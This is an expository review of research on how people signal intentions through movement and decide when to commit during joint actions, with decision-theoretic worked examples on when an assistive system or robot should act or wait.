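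One study modelled a task in which a sender's movements could reveal a target to a receiver. It treated the task as a signalling game, a model from economics and biology in which a person with private information acts first and another person responds. In an equilibrium of such a game, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a separating equilibrium, the sender moves differently for different targets, so the receiver can work out the target. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender moves the same way for every target, so the receiver learns nothing. Real players did both and, as the model predicted, signalled less when signalling cost more or when the receiver was less uncertain at the start.

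Unlike the theory of Pezzulo and colleagues, the game includes the receiver's strategy. This matters because a signal that takes extra effort is pointless if the receiver ignores it. At the coffee counter, a person has little reason to exaggerate a reach if the helper is looking at the till.

In both of these approaches, the sender responds to how uncertain the receiver is. Pezzulo and colleagues (2013) cite their earlier study in which the informed partner stopped signalling once the other's uncertainty fell. That study was almost certainly the Tower Game from Pezzulo and Dindo (2011), *What should I do next?*, in which a person and a computer built a tower of coloured blocks together. Only the person knew the pattern, such as alternating red and blue. The computer ran a probabilistic model that used the person's actions to infer the pattern and choose its own blocks. People considered the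 computer's uncertainty when deciding whether to signal, and stopped signalling once the model had inferred the pattern.

Because the partner in the Tower Game was a computer, the study can't show how people respond to another person's doubts, although later reviews cite it alongside studies of human pairs. For anyone designing an assistant, the computer partner is an advantage, because the results show that people will adjust their signals to what a machine seems to know.

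Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015), in *Interactional leader–follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, had human pairs repeat the bottle task many times. Pezzulo and Vesper (2016), in *Using sensorimotor communication to enhance on-line social interactions*, report 552 trials in eight blocks. The informed partner's grasps came in threes that followed a rule, such as up, down, up. The other partner wasn't told the rule, but if they noticed it, they could predict the third grasp from the first two.

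Candidi and colleagues compared several explanations for how much the informed partner signalled on each trial. One was based only on what the other person's hand was doing at that moment, and others were based on how closely the two had synchronized their earlier grasps. They found that informed partners relied on the history of past interactions, and that signalling improved the pair's later performance. One of the explanations was based only on the third grasp of each set, which shows whether the partner has learned the rule. Informed partners usually stopped signalling once their partner seemed to have learned it.

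People don't always stop signaling when the theory predicts they will. *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which people sometimes continued to signal to keep the communication system working. This might be sensible if restarting a system is harder than maintaining it, but it would mean that an exaggerated movement doesn't always indicate that the person thinks their partner is unsure.

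### Signalling a later goal with the first step

The signals so far concern an immediate goal, such as which target to tap next, but a helper often needs to know a later goal. Dockendorff and colleagues tested whether observers could infer a later goal from an exaggerated first step. In the first of three online experiments from 2024, 50 people watched a box move to a spot in the middle of the screen and then disappear behind a cover on its way to a near or far target. They had to say which target it was going to.

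Half of the participants saw the box slide to the middle, so they could see its speed. The others saw it jump there, so they had only the duration of the first step to use as a cue. The researchers also varied how exaggerated the differences were. Participants used the speed of the first step to judge where the box would end up. In a similar 2023 study, Dockendorff and colleagues found that people matched faster first movements with the far target and slower ones with the near target, and did so more consistently when the difference was exaggerated.

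People naturally reach faster for an object that they are going to put far away. A signal that exaggerates this difference in speed needs no prior agreement, since observers could already have learned the difference from ordinary movements.

An observer might infer the final goal from the first step by imagining the second. Dockendorff and colleagues tested this with a second step that contained no information about speed, and people could still predict the target. A third experiment showed that the second step can contribute under some circumstances. In all of these experiments, the moving object was an animated box whose signals the researchers had designed. The results show that people can read a signal about a later goal, but not how often people produce one in a real task.

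### Steady movements and surprising ones

Besides exaggerating their movements, people can help a partner by moving the same way every time, so that the partner knows what to expect. Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), in *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, studied when people use each strategy. Sixteen pairs sat at neighbouring screens and moved their mouse cursors to a target, trying to arrive at the same moment. Both people knew the target, so only the timing was uncertain. In one condition, they could see each other's screen and hand, and in the other, a partition hid both. Everyone also did the task alone before and after.

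| Average measure | Alone, before | Partner hidden | Partner visible | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability of movement time (ms) | 152 | 108 | 125 | 111 |
| Curvature of the path (cm²) | 115 | 115 | 125 | 120 |
| Gap between the two arrivals (ms) | – | 119 | 109 | – |

People moved with steadier timing when they were hidden from each other, and along more curved paths when they could see each other. The gap between partners' arrival times differed by 10 milliseconds between the two conditions, which was not statistically significant, although Vesper and Sevdalis later wrote that exaggeration in the visible condition had made partners more synchronized. Their claim is better supported by a result within the visible condition, where pairs with more curved paths arrived closer together in time, but that result comes from a regression with four predictors and only 16 pairs.

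Practice may also explain much of the drop from 152 to 108, because by the end people working alone were almost as steady as they had been with a hidden partner. Vesper and colleagues reply that steadiness predicted how well hidden pairs coordinated, which general learning would not explain. The difference between hidden and visible partners is easier to trust, because the researchers varied which condition came first.

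*Communication and action predictability* (2022) describes three experiments on joint decisions in which people could communicate to different degrees. People had less need to behave predictably when they could communicate, but when communication was limited, they both communicated and behaved predictably.

In their 2026 review, Sacheli and colleagues try to bring these strategies together. They define surprise as the mismatch between what an observer expected to see and what happened. In their view, people should make their movements more predictable when a task needs precise timing, and more surprising when the partner has to choose between alternatives. An exaggerated reach is surprising because it differs from how people normally reach, and the surprise draws the observer's attention to it.

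The same framework covers teaching. Parents also exaggerate their movements when they show an infant how to use an object. But one study found that they varied their movements more while the infant was failing to learn and less once the infant succeeded, whereas partners who are trying to coordinate usually reduce their variability. The review also describes experiments by McEllin and colleagues in which adults made larger movements both when they taught a sequence and when they synchronized with a partner, but slowed down only when synchronizing. Observers could use these differences to tell whether a person was teaching or synchronizing. Sacheli and colleagues expect adults to adapt their movements in similar ways when they coordinate with infants, but nobody has tested this directly.

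Surprise may explain why a partner notices a signal, but the partner identifies the goal by judging which goal makes the movement more likely. If the customer waves a hand in the air while reaching toward the cups, the helper will be surprised but won't learn which cup the customer wants, since the wave is equally unlikely for either. If the customer's reach swings out to the left in the same way every morning, it will soon stop surprising the helper but will remain just as informative.

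### Signals or by-products?

Some of these changes may not be signals. Two people who walk or rock side by side tend to fall into step without meaning to. Each gets information from the other's movements, but neither is trying to provide it. *The body talks* compares this to a gazelle whose tracks help a lion follow it, and concludes that most studies of the subject do not clearly separate communication from this kind of information transfer.

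The objection is strongest for steady timing. Monkeys working in pairs also make their movements less variable, and a driver may keep to a predictable line out of habit, without thinking about anyone else's uncertainty. A partner's presence can also change how people move when there is nothing to communicate. For example, the people in the previous section who aimed at a target faster when a partner would take over from them were probably not telling the partner anything.

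Exaggeration that depends on visibility is harder to explain in this way, though not impossible. Vesper and Richardson found that a full view also made the two partners' movements more tightly coupled, which could explain why the informed partner moved higher. But coupling is unlikely to explain why the height of those movements matched the distance to the next target, because the uninformed partner didn't know where that target was.

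*The body talks* treats flexibility as the main sign that a movement is a real signal. A by-product of interaction should appear whenever two people interact, while a signal should change with the alternatives and disappear when the partner no longer needs it. People signalled less when signalling took more effort, but this is only modest evidence, because people cut back on any tiring movement. They also signalled less when the receiver became less uncertain, which is better evidence. Even so, an uncertain partner probably moves more hesitantly, and the informed partner could be reacting to that hesitation out of habit. The repeated bottle task makes this less likely, because earlier trials influenced how much people signalled.

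In these replies, "intentional" means only that the behaviour responds to its drawbacks and benefits, and people may not be aware of it. Theories of language often also require that the speaker wants the listener to recognize that they are communicating. Pezzulo and colleagues don't require this, and an exaggerated reach can help a partner who doesn't realize it was exaggerated for them. Nobody yet knows how often people who exaggerate their movements want their partner to notice.

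Whether people signal on purpose affects how an observer should interpret an ordinary movement. People who can send a signal deliberately can also fake one, as a footballer does with a feint, or leave it out. If a customer exaggerates a reach only when the helper looks unsure, an ordinary reach may mean the customer thinks the helper has already understood. A helper who looks confident but has guessed wrong could then get less information than one who looks confused.

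## When do people wait for a partner's intention to become clear, and when do they commit?

An exaggerated reach gives the helper at the counter better evidence, but the helper still has to decide when to stop watching and walk to a drawer. In *Humans utilize sensory evidence of others’ intended action to make online decisions*, Lokesh, Sullivan and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of decision by varying how long two people could watch each other before they had to choose. The two people were opponents, so probably only some of the results apply to collaboration.

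### Choosing while watching an opponent

Each player held the handle of a robotic arm that moved a cursor, and both players could see both cursors. At a first beep, two targets appeared 15 cm ahead of the start and 20 cm apart. The players had to reach a target before a second beep, which came 500, 850 or 1,500 milliseconds later. The "predator" won a point if both players ended up in the same target, and the "prey" won a point if they ended up in different ones. If only one player reached a target in time, that player won, and if neither did, both lost. Twelve pairs played 150 rounds at each time limit. Another 16 pairs played in a second experiment with only the shortest and longest time limits.

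In 500-millisecond rounds, players went straight to a target and ignored where the other cursor was going. With more time, the predator's cursor increasingly followed the prey's towards the end of the reach, and the prey's moved away from the predator's. Players also committed later in longer rounds, even as a share of the round's length. The researchers measured this by how far into a round the cursor's side of the screen came to match the final target 75% of the time.

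In the 850 and 1,500 millisecond rounds, players who committed later than their opponents won more often, with correlations of at least 0.70 across pairs. Committing late in this game gives a player more time to watch the opponent and gives the opponent less information to use. The experiment can't separate these two advantages, and only the extra time to watch would be useful in a collaboration.

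### Evidence that adds up to a choice

Lokesh and colleagues described the players' choices with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists normally use for one person making a difficult perceptual judgement. The model keeps a running total that rises with evidence for one option, falls with evidence for the other, and fluctuates with random noise. The person decides when the total reaches an upper or lower bound.

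Here the evidence is the position of the opponent's cursor. The model divides the screen into small areas. For each area, at each 10 milliseconds of the round, it estimates the probability p that an opponent whose cursor is there will end up in the right-hand target. It updates these estimates after every round. It then turns p into evidence:

$$E = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

E is zero when p is 0.5, 0.85 when p is 0.7 and 2.20 when p is 0.9. Positions that favour the left-hand target give negative values. Every 10 milliseconds, the running total changes by

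$$dE_{\text{acc}} = \mu E\,dt + \varepsilon$$

where μ sets how fast evidence builds up and ε is the noise. The model also includes a delay of 200 milliseconds for the time it takes to see and process the movement. If the total reaches the upper bound, the model predicts that the opponent will go right, so a predator goes right and a prey goes left.

The bounds move closer together during the round, from 1 and −1 to about 0.5 and −0.5, so weaker evidence is enough as time runs out. The researchers set the speed of this change separately for each condition, so that the bounds had closed in by the time players typically last changed direction.

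Adding up E amounts to multiplying odds, as the helper did in the coffee example, except that the helper counted only new steps. The drift-diffusion model keeps adding evidence every 10 milliseconds while the cursor stays on the right, even though the cursor may show nothing new. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat the total as a real probability.

On rounds that players won, the model predicted their choices about as well as chance at 500 milliseconds and better when they had more time. This supports the idea that people use the other person's movement to choose. It is weaker evidence of how they decide when to stop watching, because the researchers took the timing of the bounds from the players' own movements. Two other models also fitted the data well, one in which old evidence gradually leaks away and one in which later evidence counts for more.

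### Waiting until it is too late

Players failed to reach any target more often when they had 1,500 milliseconds than when they had 500, although 1,500 is plenty for an 18 cm reach. Lokesh and colleagues show the failure rates only in a graph, but their effect size implies that about 19 of the 24 people in the first experiment failed more often in the longest rounds than the shortest. The second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers suggest that this was "paralysis by analysis", in which players waited too long for evidence.

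Players' hopes about what their partner would do may also have affected how long they waited. In some blocks of the second experiment, the predator earned three points instead of one if both players went right. With 1,500 milliseconds available, predators in these blocks ran out of time more often when the prey went left. This difference did not appear when both targets were worth the same. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the idea that predators kept waiting because they hoped the prey would go right. A helper who would prefer to go to the nearer drawer might also wait too long.

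The drift-diffusion model predicted the failures poorly, partly because it left out the time a hand needs to reach the target after the decision.

The longer people take over a decision, the less likely they are to make it, even when no one else is involved. Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* describes research in which people who had not chosen after about 3.5 seconds were, on average, unlikely to choose at all. This doesn't show that waiting causes people not to choose, because they may take longest over the hardest choices. The two-cursor experiment is better evidence, because the researchers controlled how much time people had.

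The competition could still explain much of the waiting. Each player gains by moving second, so both may hold back until neither has time left. Opponents may also feint (Filina and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2026, *Predicting Actions of a Feinting Opponent*), which makes their early movements less trustworthy. A collaborator who knows the goal instead gains by moving early and clearly, so two people with a shared goal would probably wait less than these opponents did.

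People also wait too long when nobody is trying to beat them. *Humans make an excessive number of indecisions under time constraints* reports an experiment in which people scored a point by reaching the same target as a computer agent within 1,500 milliseconds. The agent started moving at a random time, which averaged 1,000, 1,100 or 1,200 milliseconds into the round. A person who needs 450 milliseconds to see the agent move and reach the target can follow one that starts at 1,000 milliseconds, but not one that starts at 1,200. If they expect a late start, they should guess the target, and they will be right half the time.

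A model that maximized expected points was less likely to fail to choose when the agent tended to start late. But people failed to choose more often when the agent's average start was 1,200 milliseconds than when it was 1,000. They also failed more often than the model did.

In *Human Motor Planning Approaches but Fails to Achieve Optimal Indecisiveness*, Peters, who worked with one of the senior researchers on the two-cursor experiment, suggests why people may wait too long. They may prefer acting on evidence to guessing, even when guessing is better, and may forget that a guess also takes time to carry out. People did adjust their waiting in the right direction. Peters's model also ran out of time occasionally in every condition but one, so it is reasonable to accept some failures in exchange for better evidence. A wait is too long only if it goes past the best time to stop, which depends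 on how much more the person could learn and what they would lose by delaying.

### Setting off before the target is known

Instead of waiting or guessing, a person can start moving towards a point between two targets and turn when they learn which one is right.

*Sensorimotor strategy selection under time constraints* describes a task in which one person had to reach one of two targets and could start moving before or after identifying the targets' values. The values appeared only with the signal to go, and the time limit varied from trial to trial. It was best to move at once and ignore the values when time was very short, but to read them and take the more valuable target when there was more time.

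In other experiments, people must start reaching before they know which of two targets is the real one. Their hand often heads between the two, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the brain prepares a reach to each target and the hand follows the average. The other is that the brain prepares a single reach toward the middle, because the hand can still get to either target from there.

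The layout from the two-cursor experiment shows when aiming for the middle works well. Suppose the real target lights up once the hand has moved 7.5 cm.

| Start of the reach | Total distance if left is real | Total distance if right is real | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the left target | 18.0 cm | 24.2 cm | 21.1 cm |
| Straight ahead, between the targets | 20.0 cm | 20.0 cm | 20.0 cm |

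If the hand has time to travel 21 cm, aiming for the middle always succeeds, while aiming for the left target succeeds only when it is the real one. If the hand has time to travel only 19 cm, aiming for the middle always fails, but guessing a target still succeeds half the time. Once the left target is more than about 68% likely to be the real one, going straight at it gives a shorter path on average than aiming for the middle.

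If people choose the best single plan, they should stop aiming between the targets when there is too little time to turn, whereas if they average two plans, they should keep aiming between the targets as long as both are possible. In experiments that varied the speed of the reach, people aimed between the targets mainly at slower speeds, where this improved their results, which favours the single-plan explanation.

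A single flexible plan seems to explain where the hand goes better than averaging two plans does. The evidence for averaging comes partly from recordings in monkeys, whose movement-planning areas can be active for two possible reaches before the animal knows which one to make. But the brain could prepare two reaches without blending them in the movement. People also take longer to start a reach that heads between the targets than one that goes straight to either. This might be because two plans are competing, but a flexible plan could also take longer to prepare.

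The customer at the counter might likewise reach towards the gap between the cups before deciding which one they want. If so, the helper can't learn the customer's choice by watching this part of the reach more closely, because the customer hasn't made one yet. The helper could instead hedge by standing between the two drawers, and an automated assistant can do much the same.

### When partners feel each other move

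Two people carrying a table can't just watch each other and wait, because each one's movement pulls on the other. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, studied a similar situation with 15 pairs. A virtual spring connected the partners' hands. Both moved from the same start to the same end, but each had to pass through a different point on the way and could not see the other's point. They also had to keep the spring's force low, which was easiest if they went through both points together.

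All the pairs could feel the spring that connected them. One group could also see the spring's force as a line on the screen, and another could see the partner's cursor. Pairs who could see the partner's cursor learned fastest and came closest to a shared path. Pairs who could only feel the spring took turns leading, with each person pulling towards their own point and following the partner towards the other one.

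Chackochan and Sanguineti compared these movements with two simulations. One, in which each person planned as if the partner would exert no force, produced the same turn-taking. In the other, each person's plan was the best response to the partner's, and the two passed through both points together without either leading. So people with poor information committed to the part of the task they knew and gave way on the rest, rather than waiting until they knew more. Taking turns requires some extra force but much less prediction. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only five pairs in each group and the difference between groups in who led was reliable at only one of the two points.

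Seeing a partner may help because sight is more accurate than touch. Lokesh, Sullivan and colleagues found that people in a collaborative task relied mainly on sight to judge what a partner was doing, although touch is faster (*Visual accuracy dominates over haptic speed for state estimation of a partner*).

*Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) models how partners learn to coordinate over many rounds. Each simulated person predicts what the partner will do next, observes what they do, and corrects the prediction by part of the error. The size of the correction depends on how clearly they can see the partner. Suppose someone expects the partner to pass 4 cm to the left of the midline but sees them pass at 2 cm. If the prediction and the observation are equally uncertain, the new prediction is 3 cm. If the variance of the observation is nine times as large,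 the prediction moves only to 3.8 cm. A person who believes the partner is erratic corrects more, because old observations are of little use for predicting the next round.

The simulated person then chooses an action that is good given this prediction, with some randomness that decreases over the rounds. The choice rule has the same exponential form as noisy rationality.

De Vicariis and colleagues first simulated a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone or catch a stag together. A hunter's penalty is 5 units for catching a rabbit, 1 for sharing a stag, and 10 for going for the stag alone. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is more than 56% likely to do the same. The simulated hunters settled on the stag only if they could see the partner clearly and believed the partner was predictable. If they believed the partner was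 erratic, they settled on rabbits however clearly they could see the partner.

In a new experiment with the spring, the two points could be visited in either order with equal effort, so the partners also had to agree on an order. Only 7 of the 18 people who relied on touch and 9 of the 18 who also saw the force on the screen learned to coordinate, which is not a reliable difference. Some pairs kept switching orders, and some people ignored their partner altogether.

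According to the fitted model, the people who learned gave more weight to the partner's latest movement. This seems to conflict with the Stag Hunt result, where cooperation depended on believing that the partner was steady. The results probably differ because one person in the spring task had to give up their preferred order, so being willing to change a prediction mattered more. But the researchers estimated these weights from the same movements that showed who had learned, so the weights may partly just describe the learning again. The model also ignores corrections within a movement, so it can describe what people expect of a partner before they start, but not when they stop watching and commit.

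### Uncertainty about timing can make people hurry

In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* (2026), ten pairs made wrist movements at whatever pace they liked, first alone and then connected by a virtual elastic band. Both partners knew the target but not how fast the other would move.

The slower partner's usual speed predicted how fast a pair was relative to other pairs in five of the six linked conditions, while the faster partner's speed did so in only one. Even so, without added resistance, pairs moved faster than either partner had alone. For one of the targets, slower partners typically gained 30% and faster partners 20%. With added resistance, pairs moved at about the faster partner's pace.

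The study attributes the extra speed to uncertainty. The longer a movement takes, the more two people's timing can diverge and the more they pull against each other, so moving faster limits both problems. A model based on this idea was the only one tested that reproduced all the main patterns, though the study included only ten pairs. In the two-cursor game, people who were unsure which target their partner would choose waited longer if they could, but people who are unsure only about a partner's timing may do better to move quickly.

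### Preparing on an unreliable cue

People also prepare their own part of a joint action using information they know may be wrong. Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich (2026), in *Representing relations between individual contributions*, asked pairs of people to make a pattern by turning two blocks. Before the pattern appeared, a cue could show a person their own part, their partner's part or neither. The cue was always right in some sets of trials and right 75% of the time in others, and people knew which kind of set they were in.

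The table shows average response times in milliseconds, adjusted upwards for errors. It includes only trials on which the cue was not wrong.

| What the cue showed | Cue always right | Cue right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Own part | 469 | 516 |
| Partner's part | 577 | 578 |
| Neither | 628 | 618 |

A cue about a person's own part saved 159 milliseconds when it was always right and 102 milliseconds when it was not always right. People evidently still used the less reliable cue to prepare, but they seem to have committed to it less fully.

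Sometimes another cue, always accurate, told people whether the two parts would be the same or different. Combined with a cue to the partner's part, it let them work out their own. When the partner cue was always right, adding the same-or-different cue cut the average time from 603 to 552 milliseconds. When the partner cue was right only 75% of the time, the same-or-different cue still helped a little overall, but it no longer helped reliably more with a partner cue than without one. People apparently relied less on working out their own part from their partner's when the partner cue might be wrong.

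Preparing early also led to errors when the cue was wrong. In the blocks with unreliable cues, people made errors on 11.2% of these trials, compared with 2.8% of the trials where the cue was right.

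## How should an assistant weigh acting now against waiting?

People sometimes keep watching a partner after another look is no longer worth the delay. To keep an assistant from making the same mistake, its designer has to put a value on correct help, mistakes and time. The easiest way to start is to leave out time and ask only how sure the assistant should be before it acts.

### How sure is sure enough?

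*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) answered this question for LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted one, or do nothing.

Leaving the question aside for now, LookOut either acts or doesn't, and the person either wants the calendar or doesn't. Horvitz gives each of these four outcomes a value, but only two differences matter for the choice. Let B be how much better acting is than not acting when the person wants the calendar, and C how much worse it is when they don't. If the person wants it with probability p, acting gains pB − (1 − p)C on average compared with doing nothing. The gain is zero at

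$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

and LookOut should act when p is higher than this. If opening the calendar saves 6 seconds when the person wants it and costs them 10 when they don't, the threshold is 10/16, or 0.625.

The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises both C and the threshold. On a large screen the calendar covers less of the person's work, so the threshold can be lower. It should also be lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more if help doesn't come.

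Asking first usually gains less than acting when the person wants the service, and does less harm when they don't. Suppose asking saves 3 seconds if they want it and wastes 1 second if they don't. Asking is then better than doing nothing when the probability that they want the service is above 0.25, and acting is better than asking only when that probability is above 0.75. If LookOut couldn't ask, it would act above 0.625.

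Horvitz also found that people took longer to be ready to schedule anything when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages. The delay gave people time to read, but it couldn't improve LookOut's guess because the program had the whole message from the start. A helper watching a partner reach for something, by contrast, learns more about the partner's goal by waiting.

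### Paying for evidence

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave statisticians a way to decide after each observation whether to take another. The test compares two hypotheses, such as "left cup" and "right cup". For each observation, it divides the observation's probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, then multiplies these ratios together. Like the drift-diffusion model, it stops and chooses when the result reaches an upper or lower limit.

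In the cup example, a step to the right cancels a step to the left, so the test means waiting until one side is ahead by a fixed number of steps. The table applies formulas from the MIT course notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003).

| Lead required | Chance of choosing the wrong cup | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 |

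Waiting for a lead of 3 steps takes 6.4 steps on average. A helper who fixed the number of steps in advance and then chose the side with more of them would have to watch 13 to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than a sequential probability ratio test, such as waiting for a fixed lead, whichever hypothesis is true.

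The lead the helper should require before acting depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how harmful the delay would be, and the proof does not determine it. The delay may also reduce what the helper can still save.

### What is one more step worth?

Suppose the helper has seen one step to the left and believes with probability 0.70 that the customer wants the left cup, which is the large one. Fetching the correct lid now would save the customer 6 seconds, fetching the wrong one would lose 10, and doing nothing would save 0. Each further step the helper watches reduces the saving by 1 second. The break-even belief is 0.625, as it was for the calendar, so under Horvitz's rule the helper should fetch the large lid, which saves 0.70 × 6 − 0.30 × 10 = 1.2 seconds on average.

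The helper could instead watch one more step and fetch the large lid only if that step also leans left. There is a 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance that the customer wants the left cup and leans left again, and the lid then saves 5 seconds. There is a 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance that the customer wants the right cup but leans left again, and the mistake wastes 10 seconds. In the remaining 42% of cases the two steps cancel, the belief returns to 0.50, and the helper does nothing. Waiting therefore saves an average of 0.49 × 5 − 0.09 × 10 = 1.55 seconds, more than the 1.2 from fetching at once.

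Waiting is better here because it saves more time than it loses. It prevents 70% of the wrong trips to the drawer, which saves 2.1 seconds. But the helper also misses 30% of the chances to fetch the right lid, which loses 1.26 seconds, and is a second late for the others, which loses another 0.49 seconds.

If the second step leans left, the belief rises to 0.845 and the saving falls to 5 seconds. Fetching the lid immediately is then worth about 2.67 seconds, while waiting for a third step and fetching only if it agrees is worth about 1.90. The helper should fetch the lid now because waiting would prevent fewer mistakes than before.

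An assistant that acts as soon as it passes the break-even threshold acts too soon, because the threshold compares acting now with never acting, and the assistant can also act a moment later. If the belief after the first step had been exactly at the threshold of 0.625, fetching the lid would have saved no time on average, while watching one more step would have saved 1.06 seconds. With these numbers, fetching becomes better than watching at a belief of about 0.74.

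Even this comparison undervalues waiting, because a helper who sees two steps cancel doesn't have to give up. They can keep watching. To include this, let V be the value of being in a given position and choosing well from then on:

$$V_t(p) = \max\{\,0,\;\; p\,S_t - (1-p)\,C,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(p')]\,\}$$

Here p is the belief in the likelier cup, S is the saving that remains after t further steps, and p′ is the belief after the next step. The three terms are the values of doing nothing, fetching the lid and watching another step. This is a Bellman equation, and one can solve it by working backwards from the time when nothing is left to save. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* uses the same kind of equation for people choosing between two uncertain rewards, who can commit at any moment or accept a loss to learn more. For the cups, the option to keep watching raises the value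 of waiting from 1.55 to 1.79 seconds at a belief of 0.70, and from 1.90 to 2.11 seconds at 0.845. The helper should still wait in the first case and go in the second, but the belief at which it should switch from waiting to going is now about 0.76.

How confident the helper should be before acting also changes over time. In this example the threshold rises, because acting saves less and less time while a mistake still wastes 10 seconds. After three more steps, the break-even belief is 0.77. A helper who had to hand over some lid before a deadline should instead accept less certainty as time ran out.

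Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, show that the best evidence threshold can change during a decision even without a deadline. They consider someone who makes many decisions in a row and wants the most reward per unit of time. If all the decisions are equally hard, the threshold should stay constant. If some are very hard, it should fall during each decision, because a long wait suggests that this is one of the hard ones and that it would be better to move on to the next. A helper with a queue of customers should therefore give up fairly soon on studying a reach it can't interpret. If the decisions are a mix of easy and moderately hard, the threshold should stay constant or rise. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* found that people do lower their standard of evidence during a decision, and lower it faster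 when the penalty for delay is larger.

### Mistakes that are easy to undo

These results depend heavily on the 10-second penalty for a wrong lid. The next table shows the results, in seconds, at a belief of 0.70 when this penalty changes and everything else stays the same. "Keep watching" includes the option to continue watching after the next step.

| Cost of the wrong lid | Break-even belief | Fetch now | Keep watching | Left steps in a row before fetching |
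|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.60 | 3.19 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 1.20 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.83 | −4.80 | 0.56 | 3 |

A helper that can put a wrong lid back in 2 seconds needs to see only one step before acting, but one that would have to pour the drink again needs to see three. Making an assistant's actions easier to undo therefore lets it act earlier, even if its guesses don't improve. Horvitz's principles for LookOut include keeping the consequences of mistakes small. For example, if the person ignored LookOut's question, the program apologized and disappeared.

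Many actions also have a part that is easy to undo and a part that isn't. The helper can start walking to a drawer at a fairly low belief and leave the lid in its wrapper until the belief is higher. Each part then has its own threshold. (Some first moves are useful whichever cup the customer wants, and the next section deals with those.)

Acting early is less attractive when there are more possible goals. Suppose there are four cups, and each step leans towards one of them, favouring the true target over any other cup by the same 7 to 3. One step raises the belief in a cup from 0.25 to only 0.44, and fetching its lid isn't worthwhile until three steps in a row have pointed to it. With twelve cups it takes five in a row, which will almost never happen, and by then the trip gains only about a third of a second. With that many cups, the helper needs a stronger cue or some idea of what this customer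 usually orders.

An overconfident helper can expect to save time with an action that loses time on average. Suppose the first three steps all lean left, but the second and third only continue the hand's motion and add no new information. With 4 seconds left to save, a helper who treats the steps as independent will reach a belief of 0.927 and expect to gain 2.98 seconds by fetching the large lid. The correct belief is still 0.70, at which fetching loses 0.2 seconds on average. A designer can check for overconfidence by collecting all the occasions on which the assistant gave a goal about 90% probability and counting how often that goal was correct.

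### Robots that start early

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) had a simulated robot calculate whether to act or wait. A person brought the parts of a cart to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tools that joined them. It could fetch a tool before the next part arrived, put one back, exchange one for another or wait. It counted which tool had been needed at each stage of earlier carts and chose the option with the shortest expected time. Waiting would show which tool was needed, but it would add the time the person was expected to take to bring the next part.

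When a simulated partner always brought the same part next, the robot waited the first four times and fetched the tool early from the fifth time on. When the partner brought that part only 70% of the time, the robot waited twelve times. The robot's estimate of the person's speed mattered just as much. It began fetching early on the sixteenth occasion when it expected a wait of 100 time units, on the fifth when it expected 250, and on the first when it expected 500.

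At one stage the robot was holding a rivet gun and would probably need a wrench from the other side of the workbench. Putting the rivet gun away became the best choice by the second occasion, but then fetching the wrench was not the best choice on any of the 31 occasions, because a mistaken trip would have taken too long.

Hoffman and Breazeal then asked 32 people to build ten carts each, either with this robot or with one that only reacted, and had usable timings for 27 of them. The table compares the two groups, with ratings out of 7.

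| Average measure | Reacting robot | Anticipating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Delay per cart between the person placing parts and the robot using tools | 14.6 s | 10.4 s |
| The same delay in the second half of the session | 14.4 s | 6.8 s |
| Time when both were moving | 23% | 32% |
| "Contributed to the fluency of the interaction" | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| "Committed to the success of the team" | 2.8 | 5.0 |

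All these differences were statistically significant. The effect on the work was less clear. People's fastest time on a cart was significantly shorter with the anticipating robot, but their average time and their time on the last cart were not. The fastest of ten times is a generous measure, because more variable times tend to include a faster best time even if the average is the same. People also spent as much time idle with one robot as with the other.

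Hoffman and Breazeal think ten carts were too few. Some people noticed the robot was changing and tried different building orders to see what it would do, which made them harder to predict. *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice* describes their later experiment, which did find a significant gain in efficiency.

The robot in the 2007 study relied on habit alone because it could see the workbench but not the person walking over to pick up a part. It had a prior but no partial action to update it with. One participant suggested that the robot watch what they were grabbing.

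In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016), 24 people ordered smoothies from a robot arm, naming five fruits one at a time from a menu of 12. Glasses tracked their gaze, and a classifier predicted the next fruit from where they had looked, how often and for how long. The robot planned a movement once its confidence reached 0.36 and started moving at 0.43. It moved only part of the way towards the predicted fruit, going further when it was more confident. It waited for the person to ask for a fruit before grasping it, so that wrong guesses would be easy to correct.

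| What the robot did | Average time from request to grasp |
|---|---|
| Waited for the request | 8.80 s |
| Anticipated, all requests | 6.29 s |
| Anticipated, guess was right | 5.40 s |
| Anticipated, guess was wrong | 7.41 s |
| Anticipated, guess was wrong and not next to the right fruit | 8.06 s |

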